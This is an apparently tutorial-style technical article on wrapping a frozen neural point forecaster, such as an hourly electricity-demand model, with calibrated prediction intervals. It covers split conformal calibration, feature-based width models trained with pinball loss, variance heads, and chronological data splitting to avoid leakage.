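# Adding calibrated prediction intervals to a trained point forecaster without retraining it

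## What a point forecast leaves out and what an added interval promises

Time series forecasting means predicting future values of a quantity from its past, often using other information such as the weather or the calendar. Electricity demand is a standard example. Every morning the operator of New York's grid publishes a forecast of the load for each hour of the next day, and later it publishes the load it actually served. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) uses both records. In New England, day-ahead forecasts inform market decisions and the next day's operating plans, according to *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026).

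In an invented but ordinary example, a neural network runs once an hour, reads the last week of electricity demand and a temperature forecast, and returns one number, in megawatts (MW), for each of the next 24 hours. At 3 a.m., when demand barely moves, its forecasts are usually within 300 MW of actual demand. At 6 p.m., when people come home and turn on the air conditioning, it misses by more than 800 MW about one time in three. The network returns 11,000 MW for 3 a.m. and 18,000 MW for 6 p.m., with no indication that the second forecast is less reliable, and the operator still has to decide how much spare generation to keep ready for each hour.

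A point forecaster outputs a single value for each variable and future time step. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that training with squared error pushes this value towards the mean of the possible outcomes, while training with absolute error pushes it towards the median. In both cases, the output leaves out how spread out those outcomes are. A mean of 18,000 MW could describe an evening when demand will almost surely land within 100 MW of it, or one when 16,500 MW and 19,500 MW are both plausible. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, list power systems, hospital planning, finance and flood assessment among the fields where decisions depend on that spread.

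The missing spread can be added after training without changing the network. This takes some held-out data and, in the fuller version, a small second model.

### The terms

Most deep forecasters split into two parts. Write x for the input. All the layers but the last turn x into a vector of internal activations, the features z = φ(x), which might hold 512 numbers. An output layer g then turns the features into the forecast:

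ŷ = g(φ(x)).

For each future hour, g is usually a weighted sum of the features. The forecaster is frozen if no parameter in φ or g changes after training. The horizon is how many steps ahead a forecast is for.

The residual is the outcome minus the forecast, y − ŷ, and its absolute value is the size of the error. The τ-quantile of a random quantity is the smallest value that the quantity is at or below with probability at least τ. If the 90% quantile of the error size at 6 p.m. is 1,300 MW, then 90% of errors at that hour are no larger than 1,300 MW.

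A prediction interval is a range, from a lower to an upper value, meant to contain the outcome. Some papers call it a confidence interval, but statisticians mostly use that term for intervals around a fixed unknown such as a mean. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. The nominal level, written 1 − α, is the target coverage, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%. Interval length is the upper value minus the lower one, usually averaged over a test set.

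Marginal coverage is an average over all cases. If C(X) is the interval for a random input X with outcome Y, marginal coverage requires P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. Conditional coverage is stronger because it requires the same bound for a given kind of input, such as 6 p.m. on hot weekdays, or, in its strictest version, for every x. No method can guarantee the strictest version without further assumptions about the data.

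Marginal coverage alone does not make prediction intervals useful. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (Huang and Qiu, 2025) gives the example of a method that outputs an infinitely long interval nine times in ten and an empty one the tenth time. These intervals have exactly 90% coverage but give no information about the outcome.

### The simplest wrapper

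The basic recipe is split conformal calibration, which sets the width of the interval from a quantile of errors on data held back from fitting. Manokhin (2026), in *Report the Floor*, traces its quantile rule to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002 and by Vovk and colleagues in 2005. It goes one horizon at a time, say 24 hours ahead:

1. Set aside n cases that played no part in training the forecaster. Run the forecaster on them and record the n absolute residuals.
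2. Sort these from smallest to largest.
3. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let q be the k-th smallest residual. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
4. For a new case, output the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Suppose the operator draws n = 19 hours at random from a held-out year and finds these error sizes, in MW: 15, 40, 60, 80, 110, 130, 150, 180, 210, 240, 270, 310, 350, 420, 510, 600, 720, 850, 1,240. With α = 0.1, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 850 MW. A forecast of 18,000 MW becomes an interval from 17,150 to 18,850 MW.

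With too few residuals, the recipe returns an infinite interval. At the 90% level, for example, eight residuals give k = 9, which exceeds the number of residuals. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine residuals, and with exactly nine, q is the largest error. A finite 99% interval needs at least 99.

### Why the wrapper covers

The argument assumes only that the n held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable.

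Call the held-out error sizes R₁, …, Rₙ and the new one Rₙ₊₁, and suppose for the moment that no two are equal. Rank all n + 1 of them by size. Under exchangeability the new error is as likely to take any one rank as any other, so each rank from 1 to n + 1 has probability 1/(n + 1). Now, the new outcome falls inside its interval exactly when Rₙ₊₁ ≤ q, that is, when at most k − 1 of the held-out errors are smaller than Rₙ₊₁. That is the same as saying that its rank is k or lower. So

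P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). With 19 residuals this is 18/20, exactly 90%. Ties can only raise the probability. Rounding up costs little: without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1).

The proof does not depend on how good the forecaster is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) stresses that the guarantee holds even for an extremely poor model and for a small sample. A bad forecaster gets a large q, which makes its intervals wide.

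The 90%, however, is an average over possible held-out samples as well as over new cases. If the residuals are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the long-run coverage of an interval built from 19 of them has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 1,000 residuals, that shrinks to about one point. The 90% also applies to each hour separately. If misses were independent, all 24 hours of a day would fall inside their intervals on only 8% of days (0.9 to the power 24). Real misses cluster, which raises that figure, but a band that holds for the whole day has to be built differently. The interval also doesn't give the probability of a particular event, as Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out, so an operator can't use it to read off the chance of demand passing 20,000 MW.

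The larger worry is that consecutive hours of demand are not exchangeable. A heat wave produces runs of large errors, and over the years new solar panels and appliances permanently change demand. Manokhin therefore claims no finite-sample guarantee for time series and treats coverage as something to measure. Measured coverage of the plain recipe is mixed but often respectable. On electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, a version in *pyconformal* (2026) that recalibrated each horizon on all errors known so far covered 90.8% at a 90% target. The default intervals of a standard forecasting library covered 64.7%, but they were less than half as wide. On the New York forecasts, *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* calibrated each hour of the day separately, and coverage still varied between 83.3% in 2016 and 93.4% in 2019.

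### One width for every hour

Even where exchangeability holds, the recipe is flawed because it uses the same q for every case. In the running example, suppose that errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 200 MW in the two thirds of hours that are quiet and 800 MW in the remaining third, the peak hours. The value of q that covers 90% of all hours is then about 829 MW. An interval of ±829 MW reaches the promised 90% on average, but it covers practically every outcome in quiet hours and only 70% in peak hours, which worry the operator most.

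If quiet and peak hours each get their own width, quiet hours need ±329 MW and peak hours ±1,316 MW. Coverage is then 90% in both, and the average interval length drops from 1,658 to 1,316 MW, about a fifth. In this example, more accurate coverage at peak does not require longer intervals on average. The average is shorter because some hours are harder to forecast than others. If all hours were equally hard, varying the width would gain nothing.

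| | Half-width (MW) | Coverage, quiet hours | Coverage, peak hours | Average length (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One width for all hours | 829 | ~100% | 70% | 1,658 |
| One width per kind of hour | 329 / 1,316 | 90% | 90% | 1,316 |

Renewable energy forecasts show the same pattern in real data. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared methods hour by hour. One baseline widened its intervals by nearly the same amount at all hours. The baselines as a group missed the target coverage badly in the early morning and evening, and their intervals were too narrow at peak. A method that adjusted its intervals by hour came close to the target throughout the day.

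Running the recipe separately for each hour of the day is a good fix, and it may be the best one available for a forecast that comes from outside, with no access to the model. But the hour is only part of what makes demand hard to predict. Splitting by hour and by weekday or weekend gives 48 groups, and a year of held-out data then leaves about 104 cases for each weekend hour. Splitting those into ten temperature bands leaves an average of about ten cases per band. Some bands will have fewer than nine, which is too few for a finite 90% interval.

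### A width that depends on the features

Using the forecaster's features can avoid this problem. To predict 6 p.m. demand, the network already combines the hour, the temperature and recent demand into z. A small added model, the width model, can take z as input and predict a quantile, or the scale, of the error. This pools data from similar cases without anyone defining the groups by hand.

A network trained to predict the mean is not directly trained to keep information that predicts the spread, so whether z contains that information has to be tested. Some evidence suggests that it often does. When Huang and Qiu replaced their feature-based widths with a constant, average interval length rose by 42% on a solar power dataset and by 4.5% on an electricity dataset, while coverage stayed within 0.3 points of the original on both.

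The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the frozen forecaster on held-out data and record the features and the absolute residual of each case.
2. Divide these records into a fitting set and a separate calibration set.
3. On the fitting set, train the width model to predict the 1 − α quantile of the error size from the features.
4. On the calibration set, compare the predicted widths with the actual errors, and correct them by a common factor or a common added amount.
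5. In use, output the forecast plus and minus the corrected width.
6. As outcomes arrive, adjust an offset, a correction added to the half-width: raise it after a miss and lower it slightly after a hit. A constant γ, the step size, sets how far it moves.

Step 3 uses the pinball loss. For an error size s and a predicted width w, the loss is (1 − α)(s − w) if the width is too small and α(w − s) if it is too large. At 90%, each megawatt of shortfall adds nine times as much to the loss as a megawatt of excess, and the width that minimizes the expected loss is the 90% quantile of the error size. Step 6 addresses distribution shift, a change over time in how the data or the forecaster's errors are distributed. Huang and Qiu skip step 4 and rely on step 6 to correct the widths.

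### Why not retrain

Retraining the forecaster to output quantiles may well be the better choice with a small network and plenty of time, since the features could then adapt to the new task. The reasons not to retrain are mostly practical. Retraining takes compute, and Huang and Qiu note that the amount grows sharply now that people use large language models as forecasters. The operator may have spent months validating the current network and would have to revisit that work after any change to its parameters. Training for a second objective can also make the point forecast worse. And the model may belong to a provider who will not retrain it for one customer. If that provider returns only forecasts and not activations, the operator has no features to use and is limited to fixed or hour-by-hour interval widths. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and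 colleagues, 2026) groups output processing and uncertainty control as one family of ways to adapt a pretrained forecaster, separate from those that update its parameters.

### Models that already output quantiles

Many recent forecasters already predict quantiles, so they do not need a width model. This is especially true of foundation models, which developers pretrain on large mixed collections of series so that they work on new series without further training. According to Besher and colleagues, Chronos-2 predicts 21 quantiles for each future step, TiRex predicts nine, and TimesFM-2.5 has an optional quantile head. *Aurora-X* (2026) also lists Toto-2.0 among models with a fixed grid of quantiles. Timer-XL and IBM's TTM still give only points, as do many older models. Of the 53 models that Perez-Diaz and colleagues tabulated up to October 2025, 28 appear as point forecasters, including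 widely used designs such as PatchTST and iTransformer.

Models that produce their own quantiles can also be miscalibrated. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 such models and found that Sundial's 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. Chronos-2's 90% intervals covered 77% of outcomes on a Seattle traffic dataset, and a correction learned from the earliest forecasts raised coverage to 91% on the later ones. But a single correction for all forecasts, like a single interval width, can leave errors under particular conditions. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, and the correction left most of this kind of error in place. Point-only forecasters have no interval to correct, so the width model supplies one.

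## Choosing the features and setting aside the data

The width model needs features, which usually come from inside the forecaster, and error sizes, which must come from data the forecaster did not train on.

### Reading out the features

The usual choice of features is z, the vector that enters the output layer. If the model forecasts several variables at once, such as demand in each of eleven zones, z becomes a matrix with one row of features per zone, as in Huang and Qiu's setup. The output layer computes all 24 hourly forecasts for a zone from that zone's row, so the width model can take the same row as input and return 24 widths.

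Copying z out requires no change to the forecaster. In PyTorch, a hook (a function that runs whenever a chosen layer runs) can save the output layer's input to disk. One pass over the held-out data then produces both the forecasts and the features, and fitting a small model on the saved features takes very little computing.

Many forecasters, including iTransformer, subtract the mean of the input window, divide by its standard deviation, and undo both operations at the end. Then z describes the shape of the past week but may not show whether demand swung by 1,000 MW or 6,000 MW, which matters a lot for the size of an error in megawatts. One fix is to divide each residual by the window's standard deviation before fitting and multiply the predicted width by it afterwards.

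Some models also keep a separate vector for each time step or group of time steps. Averaging these gives a single vector of manageable size but can obscure information about the most recent hours, so the last vector is worth trying too.

### When only the forecasts are visible

A commercial provider may return only forecasts. Navrátil, Arnold and Elder (2020), in *Uncertainty Prediction for Deep Sequential Regression Using Meta Models*, call this the black-box setting. In their white-box setting, the model that predicts the errors also takes the forecaster's internal states as input.

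A black-box width model can still use the inputs the operator sent (hour, type of day, temperature forecast, recent demand) and the forecast itself, since errors in megawatts often grow with the level of demand. It can also use recent residuals, because large errors tend to come in runs. GARCH, a standard model of changing variance in finance and one of the baselines of Navrátil and colleagues, does this with a weighted sum. With one lag it reads

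σ²ₜ = c₀ + c₁ε²ₜ₋₁ + c₂σ²ₜ₋₁,

where ε is the residual and σ² the variance. A large miss raises the next variance, and the effect then fades at a rate that depends on c₂.

Recent residuals used as features must be ones the operator would have had when issuing the forecast. At noon today, the newest residual available for a 24-hour-ahead forecast comes from the forecast issued at noon yesterday. Sorting a table of residuals by issue time makes it easy to mistakenly use those from this morning's forecasts, whose outcomes won't be known until tomorrow.

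These visible inputs are worth saving even when the activations are available, because z may lack something they contain.

### What training on the mean can throw away

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, use an example with two inputs to show how a network trained only on the mean can lose what predicts the spread:

y = a·x₁ + b·x₂²·ε, where ε is standard normal noise.

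Here the mean depends only on x₁, and the size of the noise depends only on x₂. With b = 1, the outcome is exactly a·x₁ when x₂ = 0 and has a standard deviation of 9 when x₂ = 3. The best point forecast is a·x₁ in both cases, so a network can drop x₂ before its last layer without losing accuracy. If it does, a width model whose only input is the last layer cannot distinguish the two cases. Similarly, scattered cloud over a region with many rooftop solar panels might barely change expected electricity demand but make actual demand much harder to predict.

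They also give a condition for when the mean's features suffice to predict the spread. Write the true mean as μ(x) = H(h(x)) and the true standard deviation as σ(x) = G(g(x)), where h and g turn the input into feature vectors and H and G are output layers, linear apart from a final fixed function. Let ℋ and 𝒢 be the smallest feature spaces that suffice for the mean and for the spread. An output layer on the mean's features can represent σ exactly only if 𝒢 ⊆ ℋ, that is, if the mean's features include every direction on which the spread depends. In the example, ℋ contains x₁ and 𝒢 contains x₂², so the condition fails.

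It can fail even when the last layer keeps the relevant information, such as x₂. The noise is large at x₂ = −3 and x₂ = 3 and vanishes in between, but the output of a linear layer followed by an increasing function can only rise or only fall as x₂ increases. Errors that grow in both very cold and very hot weather would pose the same problem. A small network with a hidden layer could represent both patterns.

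This affects classifiers less. If a classifier's score changes by at most L per unit of distance in the input, then its magnitude at distance r from the decision boundary is at most L·r, so the predicted probability stays near one half close to the boundary. A regression network that outputs a mean and a separate spread has no such link between the two, so it can be smooth and still badly overconfident.

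### Heads on the intermediate layers

Earlier layers have had less opportunity to discard what the mean doesn't need. The remedy in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* is therefore to read activations from several depths, z¹, z² and so on, and to attach a variance head, a single linear layer that outputs a variance:

σ²(x) = softplus(Σₗ Wₗᵀ zˡ(x)), where softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ).

The softplus keeps the variance positive. The weights Wₗ are the only new parameters, and they minimize the Gaussian negative log-likelihood on held-out data while the forecaster stays frozen. The ensemble version fits one head per layer separately and averages the resulting normal densities, all centered on the same forecast:

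p(y | x) = (1/m) Σₗ N(y; μ(x), σₗ²(x)), with m the number of layers used.

The same heads could output a quantile of the error size instead, with the pinball loss as the training objective.

The main experiments used QM9, a dataset of small molecules with computed physical properties. For each of ten properties, Jordahn and colleagues trained a graph neural network on 110,000 molecules, fitted the variance heads on 10,000 others and tested on 10,381. They also predicted ages from photographs and used two tabular datasets, one on house prices and one on the release years of songs. They compared the variance heads with a constant variance and with four kinds of network that learn mean and variance together. They fitted a scale correction for each of these alternatives on the held-out data, which makes the comparison reasonably fair.

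The score in the table is the negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better. A drop of 0.48 means the model gave the actual outcomes about 1.6 times as much probability density, on geometric average.

| Target | Constant variance | Best jointly trained network | Linear head, last layer only | Ensemble of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy U₀ (QM9) | −2.85 | −2.98 | −0.84 | −3.46 |
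| Orbital energy gap (QM9) | −1.29 | −1.43 | 38.2 | −1.48 |
| Heat capacity (QM9) | −1.91 | −2.03 | −1.32 | −2.04 |
| Polarizability α (QM9) | −0.41 | −1.40 | −0.72 | −1.04 |
| Age from photographs | 3.43 | 3.32 | 3.79 | 3.25 |
| House prices | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Song release year | 3.60 | 3.35 | 3.37 | 3.36 |

The ensemble had the best score on nine of the ten QM9 properties. It led by 0.26 to 0.52 on four of them, which are all energies of the whole molecule, and by 0.05 or less on the other five. I would call those five ties if the ensemble didn't also take almost no extra compute.

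The post-hoc method did worse on polarizability, at least partly because its forecaster was inaccurate, which adding a width afterwards cannot fix. The mean-only network had an average absolute error of 0.077 on this property, against 0.043 for the best jointly trained network, and its error varied widely between training runs.

The last-layer column supports the worry about lost information, though the 38.2 exaggerates it. Its standard error is about as large as the figure, which fits one run in three failing badly. Linear heads on middle layers generally did better than heads on the first or last ones. To find out why the last layer did poorly, Jordahn and colleagues replaced its linear head with a small network with one hidden layer. This closed the whole gap to the best middle layer on ten of the 13 targets and part of it on U₀, but the gap remained on enthalpy and the age task. So the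 last layer usually still held the information, in a form that a linear head could not read. However, the small networks needed about a hundred times as many parameters as the ensemble, and some failed badly when the penalty on large weights was wrong.

The ensemble also needed little data. With only 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, it beat the jointly trained networks on one of the energies. Single heads were much more sensitive to the amount of data.

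Better likelihood did not make the intervals much shorter on average. At a 90% target, the ensemble covered 94.3% of outcomes, and its intervals were on average 40% longer than the constant-width intervals from split conformal calibration. A single head on all layers at once covered 89.4%, with the same average length as the constant width. The heads therefore still need the calibration step. After Jordahn and colleagues adjusted both to exactly 90% coverage, the average lengths were 0.99 and 1.02 times the constant width and the median lengths were 0.89 and 0.85 times, so the typical interval was shorter and hard cases got longer ones.

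The method also worked on two large pretrained chemistry models, UMA and AllScAIP, which predict the energy of a set of atoms and were each trained on at least 100 million molecules. With 10,000 held-out molecules, the ensemble lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.29 to −1.36 on UMA and from −0.35 to −1.94 on AllScAIP. Every layer of AllScAIP, a transformer, worked about equally well.

None of these tasks is a time series. The cases are separate molecules, photographs, houses and songs, with no drift and no overlap between neighbors. The nearest evidence on time series comes from Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025). In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, they froze two pretrained models, Chronos and MOMENT, and trained linear layers to recover known properties of artificial series from each depth. Trends and level shifts were readable from early layers, while changes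 in variance became easier to read in deeper ones, the opposite of most of the chemistry results. But neither model is a plain point forecaster, and Chronos learns to predict a distribution, so its training rewards information about spread.

The safest course is to save the outputs of several layers and compare them. The operator can fit one width model on the last layer, another on the middle layers and a third on the visible inputs alone, then compare their pinball losses on later data. If the model fitted on the visible inputs has the lowest loss, the features have lost useful information, and appending those inputs to z is an easy fix. In the two-input example, adding x₂ to z would give the width model everything it needs.

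### Why training residuals will not do

The forecaster's training data are plentiful, but residuals computed on them can be far smaller than the errors it will make on new data, because a large network can fit its training cases almost exactly, including the noise.

The Gaussian loss shows how this ruins the widths. For a case with residual r and predicted variance σ², the loss is ½[log σ² + r²/σ²], and its derivative with respect to σ² is

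(σ² − r²) / (2σ⁴).

The derivative is zero when σ² = r². If the network has fitted the case exactly, r = 0 and the derivative becomes 1/(2σ²), which is always positive. Each step of gradient descent then lowers the variance, and the derivative grows as the variance shrinks. The pinball loss has a similar effect, because if nearly all training errors are close to zero, so is their 90% quantile.

The jointly trained networks on QM9 learned their variances from training data and had this problem. On one orbital energy, their negative log-likelihoods on test data ranged from 62 to 281. Multiplying all variances by one constant, fitted on held-out data, lowered them to between −1.72 and −1.94. The networks had often ranked the cases correctly by uncertainty and got only the scale of the variances wrong. The tabular models did not have this problem, probably because their training stopped early,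 before they could fit the noise. An operator needs held-out data to tell whether a model has the problem, and anyone who has that data has no reason to use the training residuals.

### A chronological split

Each block of data should come later than the one before it, since in use the model always works on data later than any it has seen. With ten years of hourly demand, a reasonable division is:

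| Block | Share | Years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60% | 2015–2020 | Train the forecaster, with the last year for early stopping |
| Fitting | 20% | 2021–2022 | Train the width model |
| Calibration | 10% | 2023 | Correct the widths |
| Test | 10% | 2024 | Measure coverage and length |

The proportions are a judgment call. Whole years give every block a summer and a winter. The fitting set is larger than the calibration set because a width model has hundreds of weights or more, while calibration estimates one correction per horizon. Recent data is also better for calibration, which sets the overall level of the widths. Two years of hourly forecasts contain 17,520 cases but only 730 days, and errors within a day are correlated, so the result with 200 molecules is a poor guide to how much data is needed here. After the test, the operator can move the blocks forward and calibrate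 on 2024 before putting the intervals into use.

Often the forecaster has already been trained on nearly all the available data. The clean solution is to wait and collect new forecasts and outcomes. A pretrained foundation model can pose the same problem, because its training data may include the operator's own series if they are public. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, treats this as leakage and describes automatic detection as an unsolved problem. Using data recorded after the model's release avoids this leakage.

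### Validation data that already served for early stopping

Many projects have only three blocks of data, such as the 70/10/20 split into training, validation and test data that *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) includes in its comparison. Developers usually use the validation block for early stopping, in which they save the forecaster at intervals during training and keep the version with the lowest validation error. That version fits the validation cases partly by chance. A new case played no part in the choice, so its error is no longer exchangeable with the validation errors, and the coverage proof fails.

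Liang, Zhou and Sesia (2023), in *Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping*, found a way to use the same data for both purposes. Their method lets the new case take part in the choice too:

1. During training, save about 100 versions of the model.
2. For a new input x and each possible outcome y, add the squared error (y − μₜ(x))² to the total validation loss of each version t, and pick the version with the lowest sum. As a function of y each sum is a parabola, so the winner changes at only a limited number of points, which divide the possible outcomes into segments.
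3. For each segment, compute the ordinary split conformal interval with the winning version, and keep the part that lies inside the segment.
4. Output the smallest single interval that contains all the kept parts.

The new case is now used in the choice in the same way as the validation cases, and coverage is at least 1 − α under exchangeability. This leaves 75% of the sample for training, compared with 50% when early stopping and calibration each use a separate quarter. On a protein dataset with 200 to 2,000 cases in total, this method gave the shortest intervals among the methods with a coverage guarantee.

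A frozen forecaster can rarely benefit from Liang and colleagues' method. The method needs the saved versions of the model, which the owner may have deleted, and it may use different versions for different outcomes, so the interval no longer belongs to one fixed model. Its guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which hourly demand lacks. In most of their experiments, reusing the validation data without correction performed about as well, a more useful finding for the operator. They still advise against this where their method is practical, because it can fail.

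A sensible compromise is to add the early-stopping data to the fitting set and keep the calibration set untouched. Using the early-stopping data to choose among 100 saved versions of the model distorts the residuals far less than training on that data would, and fresh calibration data can correct the overall scale. Jordahn and colleagues also fitted their variance heads on their early-stopping data.

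### Windows that overlap

In the running example, each case consists of 168 hours of input and 24 hours of outcomes. The next case starts an hour later and shares 191 of those 192 hours. If the operator assigns cases to the fitting and calibration sets at random, nearly every calibration case overlaps almost completely with a case in the fitting set. The width model can then memorize the error of Tuesday's 5 p.m. forecast and look accurate on the 6 p.m. one. The calibration step therefore corrects the widths too little, and the intervals are too narrow on new data.

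Albelali and Ahmed measured the effect on point forecasts with a small recurrent network and 1,462 days of temperatures. When they cut the series into windows before splitting it, ten-fold cross-validation understated the error by up to 20.5%. With a single chronological split, the distortion was typically under 5%, because windows overlap only at the boundary. Overlap can matter more in other tasks. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), which classifies sensor recordings, starting a new window every 100 samples instead of every 2 cut the precision measured under a random split by a median of 0.256, though part of the drop came from having fewer training windows.

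Splitting the data into chronological blocks removes most of the overlap between them, and leaving a gap at each boundary removes the rest. Skipping one day of forecasts ensures that no two blocks share an outcome. Skipping eight days ensures that they share no data at all, and uses up almost none of the two years. The errors on both sides can still be correlated if a heat wave spans the boundary.

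### Constants from later data

Most pipelines standardize their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If those constants are computed from all ten years, they carry information from the test year into training, such as the fact that demand kept growing. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists this among the common forms of leakage, along with using statistics from all rows to fill gaps in the data or compress features. It recommends estimating every such constant on the training part and applying it unchanged to the rest.

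For the width model, the forecaster's scaling constants should stay as they were in training. Any further scaling of the 512 features should be computed from the fitting set alone.

Weather archives often store the temperature that occurred, while the live system receives only a temperature forecast. Residuals computed with the recorded temperatures leave out errors in the temperature forecast, so interval widths fitted to them will be too small on days when that forecast is wrong. The operator should save the temperature forecasts as issued and use them as inputs when running the model on the held-out data.

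## Fitting a model of the error size on the features

The fitting set pairs each feature vector z with the size of the frozen forecaster's error. The main decision is the training objective, because it determines what the width model estimates.

The model needs to be fitted to actual errors because the forecaster's own variability is a poor guide to them. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs a network many times with a random share of its activations set to zero and estimates the uncertainty from how much the forecasts differ. Huang and Qiu tried this on three forecasters, with 100 runs each. At a 90% target, the intervals covered between 19% and 60% of outcomes, depending on the dataset and forecaster. The spread of the runs measures only how much the forecasts vary, so it leaves out the randomness of demand itself.

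### One quantile of the error size

The simplest width model outputs one number w per horizon, the 1 − α quantile of the absolute residual, and the interval is ŷ ± w. Its training loss is the pinball loss, which weights each megawatt by which w falls short of the absolute residual by 1 − α and each megawatt of excess by α.

To see why this loss is smallest at the quantile, take all cases with the same features. Let S be their error size and F(w) the probability that S is at most w, and suppose that S has a density. The expected loss is

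L(w) = (1 − α) E[max(S − w, 0)] + α E[max(w − S, 0)].

Now raise w by a tiny amount. The loss falls at rate 1 − α for the cases with S above w and rises at rate α for the cases below. The slope is therefore

L′(w) = α F(w) − (1 − α)(1 − F(w)) = F(w) − (1 − α).

The derivative is negative when F(w) is below 1 − α and positive when it is above, so the minimum is where F(w) = 1 − α.

The same count works on a finite sample, such as the 19 errors from the split conformal example with α = 0.1. When w is between 720 and 850 MW, 17 errors lie below it and two above, so the slope of the total loss is 17 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.1. When w is just past 850 MW, 18 errors lie below it and one above, so the slope is 18 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The loss is therefore smallest at w = 850 MW, the same width that the conformal recipe gave.

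A model that could set w separately for every z would reach the right quantile for each, but a model fitted to limited data can only approximate this.

The slope depends on how many errors exceed w, not by how much. A 9,000 MW error from a faulty meter therefore has no more influence than an error just above w. This makes the fit robust but discards information, which becomes a problem at high levels.

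### The fitting stage of FFDCI

Huang and Qiu named their method Feature Fitted Dynamic Confidence Interval, or FFDCI. Its fitting stage is short:

1. Run the frozen forecaster on its validation data and save the features and absolute residuals.
2. Divide these cases at random into 80% for training and 20% for monitoring.
3. With the pinball loss, train a network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units, to output one 90% quantile per variable and horizon.
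4. Stop after 100 passes through the data, or earlier if the monitoring loss has not fallen for five passes.

Their forecasters had 256 features per variable and predicted 96 steps. A network of this size that takes one variable's features at a time has about 288,000 weights.

Without the online offset that FFDCI adds in use, the widths from this stage were too narrow. Coverage was below the 90% target on all 12 datasets, from 79.5% on weather measurements to 88.7% on solar power. The networks probably overfitted, because constant widths taken from the same validation period covered far more outcomes. They covered 94.2% on the weather data and 92.8% on ETTm1, a set of readings from electricity transformers, where the network's widths covered 81.8%. Distribution shift explains some of the network's low coverage, but shift alone can't easily explain why it was so far below that of constant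 widths.

Step 2 may have contributed, because when windows overlap, a random split lets the monitoring loss keep falling while the network memorizes individual days. The operator should split the fitting set by time instead, training on 2021 and monitoring the loss on 2022, then retraining on both years for the number of passes that gave the lowest loss on 2022.

### Separate lower and upper quantiles

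A symmetric interval is longer than necessary when errors lean to one side. Suppose that on hot evenings demand is never far below the forecast but sometimes far above it, and that the residual follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 600 MW, shifted so that its median is zero. The residual then can't fall below −416 MW. The symmetric 90% interval is ±966 MW, so no residual ever falls in the part from −966 to −416 MW, and every miss occurs when demand is above the interval.

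The alternative is to model the signed residual and output its 5% and 95% quantiles, which in this example are −385 and +1,382 MW. The interval is 1,767 MW wide, compared with 1,931 MW for the symmetric one, and half of its misses fall on each side.

Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2020), in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, make this case for skewed distributions and for distributions with several peaks. Their network outputs a lower bound l, a median m and an upper bound u, and minimizes

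ρ_{α/2}(y − l) + ρ_{1/2}(y − m) + ρ_{1−α/2}(y − u),

where ρ_τ(e) is τe for positive e and (τ − 1)e otherwise, the pinball loss for signed values. With a frozen forecaster the middle term drops out, and l and u become offsets from ŷ.

Nothing in this loss keeps l below u, and on unusual inputs the two can cross. Kivaranovic and colleagues prevent this in the output layer. If the raw outputs are a, b and c, then

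l = a, m = l + max(0, b − l), u = m + max(0, c − m).

However, the maximum is flat in b whenever b is below l, so b gets no gradient in those cases. With only two offsets, an easy smooth alternative is to set the lower one to a and the upper one to a + softplus(b), which always exceeds a.

One can also force the lower offset below zero and the upper one above it, so that the interval always contains the forecast. This is safe if the forecast is a median. But many forecasters predict the mean, and Kivaranovic and colleagues note that the mean of a very skewed distribution can lie outside its central quantiles.

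The misses don't have to split evenly between the high and low sides either. LPCI, one of the methods Huang and Qiu compared with theirs, chooses the split that makes the interval shortest. On the hot evenings, that interval would run from −416 to +966 MW. It is only 1,382 MW long, but all its misses are again on the high side, where the risk is a shortage of generation. The operator would do better to fix the split in advance, based on the consequences of each kind of miss.

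Fitting two quantiles leaves less data for estimating each one, since 5% of cases lie beyond each bound, compared with 10% beyond a single width. If errors are roughly symmetric, the absolute residual is the better target because it pools both sides. Counting the misses above and below the interval on later data shows which target to use.

Intervals between fitted lower and upper quantiles are also too narrow before calibration. In their simulations, Kivaranovic and colleagues typically had to widen the intervals by a factor that approached 1 as the training sample grew. Huang and Qiu saw a larger shortfall when they trained their forecasters to output the 5% and 95% quantiles. On the weather dataset, the resulting intervals covered 76% to 78% of outcomes. On one set of California traffic counts, a model covered 87.5% of outcomes overall but only 6.5% for the worst sensor.

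### A scale for the error

A scale model w(z) predicts the typical size of the forecaster's error from the features z. Calibration divides each held-out absolute residual |y − ŷ| by w(z) and sets q to the 90th percentile of these ratios. The 90% prediction interval is ŷ ± q·w(z). Because q sets the overall width, w(z) only needs to be correct up to a constant factor.

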